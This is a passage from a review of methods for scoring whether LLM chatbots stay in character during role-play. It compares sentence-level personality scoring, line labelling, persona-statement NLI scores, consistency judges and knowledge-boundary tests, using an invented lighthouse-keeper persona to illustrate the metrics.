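The tuned models' average ACC_atom ranged from 0.56 (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 0.67 (Llama-3-70B-Instruct). The base models averaged only 0.39 to 0.41, little better than the 0.33 expected if sentence scores were picked at random from 1 to 5. GPT-4o, which Shin and colleagues analysed most closely, averaged 0.61. The table gives its ACC_atom for each task and level of persona.

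| Task | High | Neutral | Low | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Essay | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Social media post | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o did best in the interviews, probably because the questions name the trait. A chatbot playing an introvert only has to say yes and elaborate when asked "Are you quiet around strangers?" *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) also found that models keep to their personas more consistently when tasks are more structured and provide more context. But a chatbot can describe a personality without acting on it. One playing Ines could tell an interviewer that she trusts nobody and still give the lighthouse key to a stranger at the door.

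GPT-4o also played some personalities much better than others. It was almost flawless as an emotionally stable person. As a close-minded person, it matched the persona in 79% of interview sentences but only 26% of essay sentences and 23% of sentences in posts. Shin and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences, which favours helpful and harmless answers, has pushed models towards likeable traits. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes earlier evidence that models lean towards desirable traits once they infer they are taking a personality test.

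The explanation is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it well. The three base models had no preference training and were even worse at being close-minded, with only 3% to 8% of their essay sentences matching. They followed instructions badly in general, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training. The essay topics may also have contributed. The one for openness offers a free holiday anywhere in the world, and the one for conscientiousness describes a possible gas leak at the office, which even a careless person might report.

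When Claude 3 Sonnet played a neurotic person in the interviews, 66% of its sentences matched the persona. Its sentences varied little within each answer (IC_atom was 0.94), but its answers were inconsistent on retest (RC_atom was only 0.11). Claude was apparently neurotic throughout some runs and calm throughout others, which accuracy alone would not show. RC_atom may partly reflect the instructions, because the experiment used six wordings to assign the persona, from "You are a…" to "Speak exactly like…".

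Text length made little difference to the scores. Correlations between the three measures and the number of sentences ranged from −0.31 to 0.20, and internal consistency fell slightly as texts grew longer. But ACC_atom and IC_atom measure rates and variation, so a longer text can contain more breaks in character without scoring worse. The longest texts were only a few hundred words. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) found that fidelity declines over long dialogues, especially when the chatbot has a task to complete, and that its responses become more like those of a model without a persona.

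Shin and colleagues compared shorter texts with longer ones, but that comparison doesn't show whether breaks in character tend to come late within a text. Min and colleagues found that later facts were markedly less accurate than earlier ones in the biographies they studied. A similar analysis of persona scores would need only the position of each sentence, which the program already has.

### Where the average and the sentences disagree

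The study's main example of a hidden break in character is a pair of essays by someone "neither extrovert nor introvert", both of which average out as neutral. In the uneventful essay, every scored sentence is neutral, so ACC_atom and IC_atom are both 1. The essay that swings between company and solitude has an IC_atom of 0.06 and an ACC_atom of 0, so GPT-4o can't have given any of its sentences the neutral score of 3, even the one that describes coffee as both fun and draining.

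A social media post by Llama-3-70B-Instruct is a less tidy and perhaps more typical example. Its persona is "neither conscientious nor careless". The writer dreads a deadline, has dinner with friends, watches television and offers to meet people for coffee. The thirteen scored sentences received five 2s, three 3s, four 4s and a 5. The mean of 3.08 passes easily, but only three sentences are neutral, so ACC_atom is 0.23, while IC_atom is 0.50. A sentence that leans slightly to one side lowers ACC_atom as much as an extreme one, although one might expect 2s and 4s from a person of middling conscientiousness.

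We can see how common such cases are by comparing the share of GPT-4o's responses that pass on their overall score with the share of its sentences that match.

| Persona and task | Mean score | Responses that pass | Sentences that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither extroverted nor introverted, essay | 2.69 | 90% | 40% |
| Neither extroverted nor introverted, post | 3.05 | 100% | 50% |
| Neither emotionally stable nor neurotic, essay | 3.41 | 60% | 9% |
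| Introverted, essay | 1.80 | 100% | 87% |
| Neurotic, post | 2.64 | 28% | 59% |

In Shin and colleagues' detailed results, the share of responses that passed exceeded the share of sentences that matched the persona by at most 16 percentage points for low-level personas across all twelve models, but by as much as 67 points for neutral ones. The 67-point gap occurred when Mistral-7B wrote essays as someone neither emotionally stable nor neurotic: 88% of the essays passed, but only 21% of the sentences matched. These results don't fit the paper's statement that the disagreement arises mainly with low-level personas, whose texts pass on average despite containing sentences that contradict the persona.

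The introvert's essays still show the effect of averaging. All of them passed, although 13% of their sentences did not match. GPT-4o's essays had about twelve scored sentences each, so that is one or two mismatches per essay. This is an upper limit on the number of real breaks, because some of those sentences may have scored 3, which is neutral rather than outgoing.

With the neurotic posts, the average was the stricter test. Most sentences matched the persona, but enough were calm to push the typical mean above 2.33, and nearly three quarters of the posts failed. An essay Mistral-7B wrote as an emotionally stable person failed in the same way. Seven of its ten scored sentences matched, but a few anxious ones lowered the mean to 3.6, just below the pass mark of 3.67.

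Part of the gap for neutral personas comes from the scale. A mean counts as neutral anywhere between 2.33 and 3.67, but a single sentence has to score exactly 3. GPT-4o may also be biased against giving a 3 for some traits. In the interviews, no model matched "neither emotionally stable nor neurotic" in more than 14% of its sentences, compared with 30% to 70% for "neither agreeable nor disagreeable". It is hard to write a sentence about one's feelings that a judge would place exactly between calm and neurotic, so the low figure may be due as much to the question as to the models.

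Sentences that deserve a 3 are also hard to separate from those that should be dropped. "Had coffee in the morning," from the uneventful essay, could reasonably count as neutral evidence or as no evidence. If GPT-4o drops many such sentences, the remaining ones will lean one way or the other, and a neutral text will look less neutral than it is. The check with human annotators can't settle this because they only compared sentences that GPT-4o had already scored differently.

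### How much is new?

Over the whole experiment, ACC_atom correlated at 0.91 with accuracy based on overall scores. RC_atom correlated at 0.98 with the equivalent measure for overall scores, which uses their standard deviation across runs. For comparing which model or persona does better, the simpler measures would usually give much the same answer.

The near-perfect match for retest consistency is partly arithmetic. When scores only have to move in one direction to turn one distribution into the other, the EMD equals the difference between the two means. The Llama post with a mean of 3.08 has a companion from the same prompt, written in a much grander style, with a mean of 4.67. The difference is 1.59, so the means alone give an RC_atom of 1 − 1.59/2, or 0.21. The EMD adds information only when scores have to move in both directions, as with the two essays about company and solitude, which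 have about equal means but an RC_atom of 0.

IC_atom provides most of the new information. Its correlation was only 0.40 with overall accuracy and 0.37 with overall retest consistency. The correlations among Shin and colleagues' three measures range from 0.44 to 0.51, so their description of the measures as orthogonal, which normally means unrelated, is too strong.

Some of this relationship also comes from the limits of the scale. On a five-point scale, almost every sentence in a text with a mean of 4.97 has to score 5, so the text's IC_atom must be at least 0.83. A text with a mean of 3 can have any IC_atom from 0 to 1. High internal consistency is therefore easier to achieve for an extreme persona than for a neutral one, and comparing IC_atom between the two can mislead.

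The "overall" score in this study seems to be the mean of the sentence scores rather than one rating from a judge who read the whole response. It matches that mean exactly in all five worked examples. The study can therefore show what averaging hides, but not whether a judge rating the whole response would notice the break. Such ratings might agree with ACC_atom less than 0.91 suggests, particularly if the judge overlooks things or reacts strongly to one terrible line.

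*Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) cites Shin's study, among others, for the claim that LLM judges overrate fluent responses that are out of character. Shin's experiment didn't test that claim, though it may be true. Once a program has scored every sentence, it can compute the mean, the share of matches and the spread without further scoring, so there is little reason to report only one of them.

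### Is a mixed personality out of character?

The essay about company and solitude gets an accuracy of 0, but many readers would think the writer sounds like an ordinary person of moderate extraversion, who enjoys coffee with friends, tires of it, reads alone and later regrets going out again.

Research on personality supports that reading. *How Stable, Really?* describes studies by Fleeson and Gallagher in which people repeatedly reported how they had behaved over the previous half hour. A typical person regularly showed most levels of most traits, and behaviour varied more within one person over time than between people. In *How Is Variety in Daily Life Related to the Expression of Personality*, more than 900 people reported on their behaviour over six days. Only 16% of the variance in extraversion was between people, and the rest came from the same people acting differently at different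 times. The researchers caution that answers to questions about being quiet or talkative may be especially likely to change from moment to moment.

Some psychologists consider a person's average behaviour an incomplete indicator of personality, so they describe a trait by the whole range of that behaviour. *Relating Neuroticism to Emotional Exhaustion* explains this "density distribution" approach. Shin's team also argues that an average is incomplete, but IC_atom deducts points for variation, which the psychologists treat as part of the personality.

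Still, people's behaviour varies over hours and days. If Ines were cold in one sentence and infatuated in the next, with nothing to explain the change, studies of daily life would not make it convincing. The essay is easier to defend because it covers a whole day and gives a cause for each change of mood. GPT-4o could not take those causes into account if it saw only one sentence at a time.

The wording of the persona matters too. "Neither extrovert nor introvert" could describe someone who is always moderate or someone who is sometimes one and sometimes the other. A developer who wanted a consistently moderate character should reject the essay, while one who wanted a character who varies should reject the uneventful one. Ines's profile is clearer. She distrusts strangers, so "you wonderful man" is out of character, however much real people vary.

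One remedy would be to compare a response with a target range of scores instead of a single level, using the EMD to measure the difference. A target for Ines might allow a few sentences of gruff kindness but no adoration. For a character from a novel, the target could come from the character's own lines. This would be fairer to lively characters, though someone would have to decide how much variation to allow each persona.

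The study also has no human baseline, so we don't know what IC_atom an actual introvert's essay would get. PICon, a question-based test described on the website OpenTrain, did include people. Seven groups of persona chatbots scored below its 63 human participants on internal consistency, agreement with real-world facts and consistency when repeating answers. However, PICon counts contradictions, and a person can be sociable at noon and withdrawn at night without contradicting themselves.

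### Later studies

No study seems to have directly replicated the experiment with newer models or with human labels for breaks, though several later studies address related questions. *Stable Personas* (2026) repeated conversations under identical conditions and found that fluctuations between them accounted for only about 7% of the variance in persona scores, while the assigned persona accounted for about 90%. That suggests more stability than GPT-4o's low RC_atom for some personas, but the persona scores came from self-reports and observers' overall ratings, so they don't show whether individual lines were out of character.

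*FATE-5* (2026) comes closer to role-play because it uses dialogue. It pairs two agents with different target levels of a trait, and judges pick the one that shows more of it. The judges were three newer LLMs and 59 people, with the people providing 984 evaluations. The combined ratings had a split-half reliability of 0.90. Like Shin's annotators, these judges compared the strength of a trait, so they could rank the agents correctly even if either one produced several out-of-character lines. Few tests exist for the evaluation methods themselves, so *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* builds three sets of diagnostic examples from existing dialogues.

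Shin and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. They tested only personality, although they expect the method to work for anything with a measurable scale, such as political leanings. They also warn that another scoring model might give different results. GPT-4o scored its own writing as well as the other eleven models', and they suggest combining several scoring models or involving people.

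They say their measures should complement, not replace, ratings of whole responses, because a sentence may need its context. They also defend scoring sentences by noting that more than 80% carried some sign of personality. That was true of GPT-4o in every task, but only 68% of the sentences in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's essays could be scored. The tasks were also designed to bring out the trait being tested, so the share could be much lower in ordinary role-play, where Ines might spend several turns discussing lamp oil.

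Finally, they accept that a single score can hide an inconsistency within a sentence, as with the coffee that was both fun and draining. They suggest scoring phrases, pieces of information or longer stretches of discourse instead.

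## What other units can a response or a persona be divided into?

Sentence-level trait scoring missed Ines's phone. To catch it, a judge has to ask a broader question about each line or start from what the profile says about her. Researchers have tried both. They have also compared a character's lines with each other and checked the facts in a response against what the character could know.

### Dialogue lines

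Ma, Huang and Lin (2025), in *DramaBench*, tested how well eight language models continue drama scripts. They cut 1,103 short English scripts roughly in half, usually at a scene break, and had every model write its own second half. An LLM wrote a profile of each character's personality and way of speaking, based on the first half. The judge, Qwen3-Max, then labelled each line of dialogue in the new half as in character, neutral or OOC. A line is OOC if it violates the profile, as when a polite character turns rude with nothing leading up to it. It is neutral if it is too generic to judge. The main measure is

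OOC rate = OOC lines / all dialogue lines

Without the neutral label, the judge would have to count a line as generic as "Touch nothing" as either good evidence of Ines's character or a mistake. The label also makes possible a second measure, the share of lines that are positively in character, which Ma and colleagues call voice distinctiveness. If a chatbot playing Ines only ever said "Yes" and "Wait", it would have a perfect OOC rate of 0, but its voice distinctiveness would also be 0.

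The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same script. A 31-line continuation by Claude Opus 4.5 has an OOC rate of 0 but a distinctiveness of 48.4%, which means the judge labelled only 15 lines in character and the other 16 neutral. Ma and colleagues present it as a success in which all 31 lines match the characters perfectly.

Neutral lines lower the OOC rate because they count in its denominator. Suppose each of Ines's six sentences is a separate line, with "Touch nothing" neutral and the phone and gushing sentences OOC. Her rate is 2/6, or 33%. Six more neutral lines would halve it to 17%, even though the number of OOC lines would stay the same. Excluding neutral lines, as Shin's program excludes unscored sentences, would make the rate 40% in both cases.

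However, the judge might give all six sentences of Ines's response a single label if nobody interrupts her, because a line in a script is often a whole speech. The judge could also miss the phone, because the profile covers personality and speech. DramaBench has a separate measure for factual contradictions, in which the judge lists hard facts from the first half, such as a character's broken leg, and checks whether the second half contradicts them. That measure would catch the phone if the first half had established the year.

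The average OOC rate was 0.97%, and 87.1% of the continuations had no OOC lines. The continuations that did have OOC lines therefore averaged about 7.5%, or one line in thirteen. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average of the eight models, at 0.6%, but the judge labelled every line in one of its scripts OOC.

All these figures depend on a judge that did badly when Ma and colleagues checked it against human experts' annotations of 188 of the scripts. Its results for character consistency did not correlate with the experts' (r = −0.04), and for factual contradictions the correlation was 0.48. Ma and colleagues blame bias in the judge and advise caution about the rankings. The rarity of breaks may also have contributed, because a correlation is hard to detect when nearly every script scores zero. Either way, the study gives no good reason to believe that the true rate is near 1%.

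### Persona statements

Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, divide the profile but not the response. They write the profile as statements with one fact each, such as "Alice is a guitarist", and test the whole response against every statement. If the user asks about Alice's job, her response should convey that she is a guitarist, which Peng and Shang call an active constraint. If the user asks about something unrelated, her response only has to avoid contradicting that fact, which they call a passive constraint. Their measure is the Active-Passive-Constraint (APC) score.

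The test relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how one text (the premise) bears on the truth of another (the hypothesis). The premise entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis follows from it, contradicts the hypothesis if the two can't both be true, and is otherwise neutral. "Ines distrusts all strangers" entails "Ines distrusts the stranger at the door", contradicts "Ines trusts the stranger at the door" and is neutral towards "Ines has a cat". Researchers had used NLI on personas for years, and *MoCoRP* (2025) describes two datasets made for this, one built from conversations with assigned personas and one for detecting contradictions.

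The APC score uses the profile statement as the premise and the response as the hypothesis. Almost every response would fail a strict entailment test, since "Alice is a guitarist" doesn't entail "I'm a guitarist, and I love it". In practice, entailment seems to mean that the response conveys what the statement says.

Classifiers estimate the probabilities of relevance, entailment and contradiction, which Peng and Shang combine for each statement:

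P(satisfied) = P(relevant) × P(entailed) + (1 − P(relevant)) × (1 − P(contradicted))

The APC score is the sum over all statements, or the number of statements the response can be expected to satisfy. With a long profile, most statements are irrelevant to any one question, so even a poor response satisfies most of them. Peng and Shang wrote 599 statements about Martin Luther King, and eight chatbots playing him all scored between 468 and 481. To make the differences easier to see, they subtract the score of a response that is neutral towards everything, which leaves

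ΔAPC = Σ [P(relevant) × P(entailed) − (1 − P(relevant)) × P(contradicted)]

On this scale, the same eight chatbots scored from 6.8 to 19.9.

Suppose Ines's profile has four statements, the stranger asks to come in, and the classifiers assign their answers a probability of 1. Her six-sentence response would then score as follows.

| Statement | Relevant to the request? | Ines's response | ΔAPC |
|---|---|---|---|
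| Ines distrusts strangers | Yes | Contradicts it | 0 |
| Ines is taciturn | No | Contradicts it | −1 |
| Ines lives in 1880 | No | Contradicts it | −1 |
| Ines keeps a lighthouse | No | Doesn't contradict it | 0 |

The total is −2, compared with 0 for a neutral response and 1 for one that shows her distrust and contradicts nothing. Oddly, the formula gives the same score for contradicting a relevant statement as for ignoring it, so adoring the stranger scores the same on the first row as changing the subject.

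Good and bad rows can also cancel each other out. An older NLI measure, the C score, already had this problem because it adds 1 for every entailment and subtracts 1 for every contradiction. In an example from *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025), a dialogue with a contradiction scores 2 and one without scores 1. The paper therefore also reports a contradiction ratio, which would suit the APC score too.

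#### How the APC score compared with an overall score

Peng and Shang had GPT-4 label about 27,000 examples for relevance or entailment, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. The classifiers matched GPT-4 about 92% of the time on characters that weren't in their training data. For the main test, Peng and Shang invented an introverted guitarist (Alice), a rigorous professor (Bob) and a secretive spy (Eve), so that no chatbot could have been trained on them. Seven versions of a chatbot answered ten questions as each character, and people who had memorised the characters' profiles rated the answers from 0 to 10.

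GPT-4 also gave each answer one overall score, following the same instructions as the human raters. Peng and Shang trained a small model to give overall scores too. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the seven chatbots correlated with the raters' ranking.

| Character | Statements | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, APC | Small model, overall | Small models, APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
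| Bob | 19 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Eve | 30 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

The overall scores did worse as the profiles got longer, while the APC scores held up. In individual cases, Peng and Shang found that the overall judge tended to give a high score once a response contained something correct, overlooking missing information and sometimes contradictions. This suggests the judge failed to detect the breaks, rather than detecting them and averaging them away. But Peng and Shang don't count the missed contradictions, and each correlation is based on only seven chatbots. The test also ranked chatbots, so it doesn't show how reliably the APC score identifies a faulty response.

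A low APC score can be traced to particular persona statements. For one of Alice's answers, the classifiers found that she left out where she plays music and contradicted her introversion. But they can't mark the words responsible, because they read the response as a whole. In Ines's response, the four good sentences might still sway a classifier.

The score also depends on what the profile includes. Peng and Shang asked a chatbot playing Spartacus, the Roman gladiator, to recommend books on the programming language C++, and it did. After they added a statement to the profile that Spartacus has no idea of modern technology, it said it didn't know about the subject. They consider both answers faithful to the profiles the chatbot was given. By that standard, Ines's phone is an error only if her profile says when she lives. Every statement counts equally, so a trait that appears in two statements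 counts twice.

*Eval4Sim* (2026) divides both the response and the persona, pairing every turn with every profile statement. It reports the share of pairs that an NLI model classifies as contradictions with at least 70% confidence, and each of these pairs shows which turn conflicts with which statement. However, the rate can look low even when there are several contradictions. Pairing Ines's six sentences with her four statements gives 24 pairs, of which three are contradictions, so her rate is 12.5%. The phone conflicts with 1880, and the gushing conflicts with both her distrust and her taciturnity.

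### Lines checked against the profile and against each other

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies models that play therapy patients, students and people making small talk. Developers use such simulated people to train and test other AI systems, so a simulated depressed patient who cheers up after one kind word is a practical problem. The paper uses three measures, with one turn by the simulated person, usually a sentence or two, as the unit and Llama-3.1-70B as the judge.

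**Prompt-to-line consistency** compares each line with the profile. The judge sees the line without the rest of the conversation, describes the intention behind it and decides whether it conflicts with the profile. The score is the share of lines that don't:

C = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

T is the number of lines, P is the profile and rₜ is line t. J is 1 if the judge finds the line consistent with the profile and 0 if not. If we treat Ines's six sentences as separate lines, four pass and her score is 0.67.

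**Line-to-line consistency** ignores the profile. The judge reads the conversation so far and lists any earlier lines by the same speaker that clearly conflict with the new one. A single conflict is enough to fail the line, which is why the formula takes the minimum over earlier lines:

C = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ﹤ₜ J(rᵢ, rₜ)

The sum starts from the second line, since the first has no earlier line to conflict with. Ines's gushing line probably fails because it clashes with "State your business". The line about the phone passes because she hasn't said anything about the date. Her score is 4/5, or 0.80. If she had gushed in every line, it would have been 1.

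The third measure, **Q&A consistency**, uses five multiple-choice questions that the judge writes from the profile. After each turn, the chatbot answers them in character, with the profile and conversation in its prompt, and the judge compares its answers with the correct ones. The score is the share it gets right. The questions test whether the chatbot can still report who Ines is, so it could warmly praise the stranger and still correctly answer that she distrusts strangers.

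Prompt-to-line and line-to-line scores often diverged. When Gemma-2-2b played students with particular learning styles, its prompt-to-line score was 0.51 and its line-to-line score was 0.93. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.62 and 0.99 in small talk, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.46 and 0.89 as a patient. Abdulhai and colleagues found that in longer conversations, two models' prompt-to-line scores tended to fall while their line-to-line scores rose. They suggest that the out-of-character lines are consistent with one another. But in small talk, Llama-3.1-8B's prompt-to-line score rose from 0.49 in 10-line conversations to 0.71 in 60-line ones.

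The verdict also depends on what the judge counts as a conflict. *PICon* (2026) tells its judge to look for incompatible facts or logical inconsistencies, such as giving two different ages, and to read ambiguous statements charitably. Ines would probably pass under those rules, since it is logically possible to bark at a visitor and then be delighted to see him.

#### Agreement with people

In a 75-question survey, Abdulhai and colleagues showed people the profile, the conversation so far and one line, and asked them to rate the line's consistency from 1 to 6. They counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent and compared the results with each measure.

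| Simulated person | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line | Q&A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 75% | 94% | 50% |
| Student | 90% | 90% | 72% |
| Patient | 88% | 90% | 78% |

Pairs of people agreed about 73% of the time. After correction for chance, average agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.55 between the judge and people and 0.30 among people. These figures come from the paper's tables. Its main text gives lower averages, 0.40 and 0.06, and doesn't explain the difference. Abdulhai and colleagues wanted to compare the judge with the human consensus, which is steadier than any one person's opinion, so the judge's higher agreement doesn't show that it is better than a person.

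They adopted prompt-to-line consistency as their main measure because it took less computation and, they say, matched human intuition best. The table doesn't support the second reason, since line-to-line consistency did about as well or better in every row. The agreement percentages also don't show how many breaks the judge caught. When most lines are fine, a judge that never found a conflict would still agree with people on most lines, despite missing every break.

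Judging a line in isolation can also produce false alarms. One simulated patient, a construction manager called Henry, hides his feelings behind jokes. After a therapist has pressed him for several turns, he admits that he is afraid people will find out he isn't as put together as he pretends. The judge marked this as inconsistent with his profile, but someone who had read the whole conversation might think the therapist had persuaded him to open up.

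### Claims checked against what the character could know

A true statement can still be out of character, as when Lestrade confirmed a deduction made in his absence. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024) describes another such error, called point-in-time hallucination, in which a chatbot playing the young Harry Potter mentions something that happens to him later, which a fact-check against all the Harry Potter books would not catch.

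*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits the text given to the fact-checker. Sadeq and colleagues divided film and play scripts from 1,152 storylines into events and recorded when each one happens. An LLM turns a chatbot's response into a list of atomic facts, written as plain statements about named people, and checks each fact against relevant passages from the script. For questions set in a particular scene, the passages come only from events up to that point. The score is the share of facts that the passages support, as in FActScore. Because a chatbot could get a high score by saying little, the paper also reports the number of supported facts per response.

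The chatbots answered several kinds of question. Some had a false premise, such as asking Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock of *Star Trek* had influenced him. A GPT-3.5 chatbot accepted the friendship and called Spock a wise mentor. Other questions were set early in a story. A chatbot playing Ruffnut in *How to Train Your Dragon* called Hiccup "our own fearless leader" after his first day of training, long before he had earned the description. Of the facts GPT-3.5 stated, 61% were supported on the false-premise questions and 65% when it continued a dialogue from the script.

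An unsupported fact isn't necessarily a break in character. If Ines mentioned that she'd had soup for dinner, no passage would support it, but it wouldn't be out of character. Sadeq and colleagues had to go through the unsupported facts by hand to find those that revealed future events. For GPT-3.5 continuing a dialogue, they counted 57 per 100 responses. The published averages imply roughly 225 unsupported facts per 100 responses, so only about a quarter of them revealed future events. Some of the others were surely errors of other kinds, but the support score can't distinguish those from harmless details.

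Ines's response contains about seven claims. The two about her phone would fail a check against a source set in 1880. "State your business" and "Touch nothing" are orders, so they contain no claims. Her gushing line, rewritten as claims, becomes something like "Ines is delighted that the stranger came" and "The stranger may stay as long as he likes". A checker might notice that the first conflicts with her distrust, but the rewriting removes the gushing style.

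#### Who could know what

Sadeq and colleagues assume that a character knows everything that has happened in the story so far, even in scenes where the character was absent. Tang and colleagues instead record which characters could know each fact. A character could know a fact because they took part in the event, witnessed it, belong to an organisation in which it was public, or live in a world where everyone knows it. In Tang and colleagues' multiple-choice test, ordinary retrieval from the novel raised the share of answerable questions that the model got right from 36.4% to 63.8%, but the model declined only 10.0% of the questions the character couldn't have answered, down from 38.2%. The full system, which restricts each character to facts they could know and memories of their own scenes, got 68.1% of the answerable questions right and declined 81.2% of the others.

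*CHARM* tests whether chatbots fail to recognise the limits of a character's knowledge or recognise them and answer anyway. In separate tests, GPT-4o correctly denied knowing things outside the character's world 91% of the time, but declined only 19% of concrete questions about them. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on the concrete questions but declined only 64%. A chatbot might therefore deny that Ines has heard of a wireless, then explain how to tune one. The tests were multiple-choice, which makes scoring easy but isn't how people role-play.

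Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found a way to test free replies. Suppose two men outside the lighthouse whisper that they have hidden a compass in the boathouse. The chatbot's prompt contains their words but says that Ines can't hear them. In a twin version of the scene, they have hidden a ring in the cellar. A friend then asks Ines what the men said. The score for a reply is

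net use = mentions the hidden fact (1 or 0) − mentions the twin's fact (1 or 0)

If Ines guesses "the boathouse" in both versions, she scores 1 in one and −1 in the other, so the scores cancel out. She scores 1 in both only if her replies follow the whispers.

Across eleven open-weight models, average net use was 72 percentage points for speech the character couldn't hear and 67 for speech in a language the character didn't know. Most of the models could correctly state what the character could hear and understand, so, as in CHARM, recognising the limit wasn't enough to make them respect it. Five of six proprietary models stayed at 9 points or below in the main tests. But small changes in the prompt could have large effects. Rearranging the scene information alone raised the open-weight Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points.

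Zhang scores the replies with a fixed list of objects, places and synonyms instead of an LLM judge. The scores matched human labels on 773 of 782 replies, much better agreement than Abdulhai and colleagues or Ma and colleagues got from their judges. But the task is far easier, because the scorer only checks for facts that Zhang planted and would miss, for example, a phone that the chatbot brought up on its own.

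### What each unit can find, and at what cost

The table is based on the assumptions that Ines's six sentences are separate lines containing seven claims in total, and that her profile has 30 statements, like Eve's. The number of calls includes calls to small classifiers and, for the questions, to the chatbot.

| Unit | Breaks it can find | What it points to | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue line with three labels | Trait, style, speaking as an AI; period if the profile gives it | The line | 1 to 6 |
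| Persona statement (APC) | Conflicts with the profile, and relevant facts left out | The statement, but no place in the response | 60 |
| Line against profile | Trait, style, period or speaking as an AI, if the profile rules it out | The line | 6 |
| Line against earlier lines | Contradictions and sudden changes | The line and the earlier ones it conflicts with | 5 |
| Questions about the profile | Wrong answers about the persona | The turn after which the answer was wrong | 65 |
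| Factual claim | Knowledge and period | The claim, which a reader can trace to a line | 8 |

Labelling lines can take just one call because a judge can label a whole script at once, though the individual labels may then be less accurate. APC needs two classifications per statement, one for relevance and one for entailment. The questions take the most computation because the judge writes five of them, and then after every turn the chatbot answers all five and the judge grades the answers.

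Calls vary widely in how much computation they need. Peng and Shang's classifiers handle about 150 items a second, so even the 599 statements about Martin Luther King would take only about eight seconds per response. Each line-to-line call sends a large model the whole conversation up to that line, so the total amount of text grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Checking claims takes few calls, but someone has to supply a script or detailed profile and keep track of what has happened so far.

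For Ines, checking each line against her profile probably gives the best results for the number of calls. If her profile gives the year, six calls could catch both the phone and the gush and identify the lines that contain them. Line-to-line checking would probably catch the gush but miss the phone, while claim checking would be more likely to catch the phone than the gush.

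## What changes when the judge lists flaws instead of giving a grade?

When listing flaws, the judge reads the whole text before naming each violation, its type and its severity. This avoids the problem with Henry, the simulated patient, who failed a consistency check because the judge saw his confession without the conversation that led up to it. A formula then turns the list into a score, as in the MQM scheme for translation. The developer can also use the list to look into each failure.

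### Three lists for one response

Suppose a judge gives each flaw a severity from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe), and the formula deducts 5 points from 100 for each point of severity. Three judges might list the flaws in Ines's six sentences as follows.

| Flaw | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Strict judge who merges flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a phone in 1880 (period) | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Adores a stranger (trait) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
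| Gushes (style) | Not listed | 3 | Merged with the trait flaw |
| Total severity | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| Score | 75 | 40 | 55 |

All three judges found both bad sentences. Their scores still differ by up to 35 points because they disagree about how bad an anachronism is and whether a gushing sentence contains one flaw or two.

These choices can also change which of two responses scores higher. If Ines were slightly too talkative in all six sentences of another response, with a severity of 1 each time, that response would score 70. The lenient judge would rate the response with the phone and the gushing above it, while both strict judges would rate the talkative one higher. Under this formula, five small slips lower the score as much as one complete break.

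### CoSER's acted scenes

The formula comes from *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), and most of the later studies discussed here use it. The CoSER benchmark uses dialogue from 771 well-known books. The test uses 200 held-out conversations from the last tenth of the books, and a model has to act out each scene again.

The model plays all the characters in turn. For each one, it receives a description of the scene, profiles of the people involved and the character's motivation. It writes the character's speech, actions and private thoughts that the other characters can't see. A second model supplies events in the surroundings. A third chooses who speaks next and can end the scene, which otherwise stops after 20 turns.

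The judge, GPT-4o by default, reads the new scene without the private thoughts. It also gets the original dialogue and a plot summary. It lists flaws in four separate requests, one for each dimension:

- **Character fidelity** covers language, knowledge, personality, behaviour and relationships.
- **Anthropomorphism** covers self-identity, emotional depth, coherence of the persona and social interaction.
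- **Storyline quality** covers narrative flow and logic.
- **Storyline consistency** covers whether the characters react as they did in the book.

Ines's gushing could cost her points twice, under personality in one dimension and coherence in another. Her phone belongs under character fidelity.

The basic score for each dimension is

s = 100 − 5 × Σv

where v is the severity of each flaw. The overall score is the mean of the four dimensions.

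The penalty, like other totals, grows with length, so a model that averages 0.3 points of severity per turn would score 85 after 10 turns but 70 after 20. Wang and colleagues therefore add 1.5 points for every turn, a figure they chose by statistical analysis:

s = 100 − 5 × Σv + 1.5 × T

T is the number of turns. The model in this example now scores 100 at either length.

Harmless turns add points, so a score of 100 no longer means a flawless scene. By the formula as printed, a flawless scene of 20 turns would score 130, and ten harmless turns cancel a flaw of severity 3. Good text can therefore dilute bad text here too, although a model can't exploit this simply by talking longer, because another model decides when the scene ends.

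GPT-4o scored 48.95 for character fidelity, the highest of the 21 models tested. If its scenes ran to the full 20 turns, that score corresponds to about 16 severity points per scene. Without the list of flaws, a reader couldn't tell whether those points came from three complete breaks or sixteen trivial slips.

### Agreement with people

To check the judge, three people each rated 20 scenes, 60 in total, giving a score from 1 to 10 to the versions written by seven of the models. Comparing the seven versions of a scene took about 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues then measured how well various scoring methods agreed with these people's preferences among the models.

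| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Flaw listing by GPT-4o | 68.6% |
| The same, without length correction | 64.5% |
| The same, without the original dialogue | 64.3% |
| The same, without the rubrics | 65.1% |
| The same, with all dimensions in one request | 65.2% |
| Flaw listing by DeepSeek-V3 | 65.1% |
| Flaw listing by DeepSeek-R1 | 77.5% |
| The same, without the original dialogue | 77.2% |
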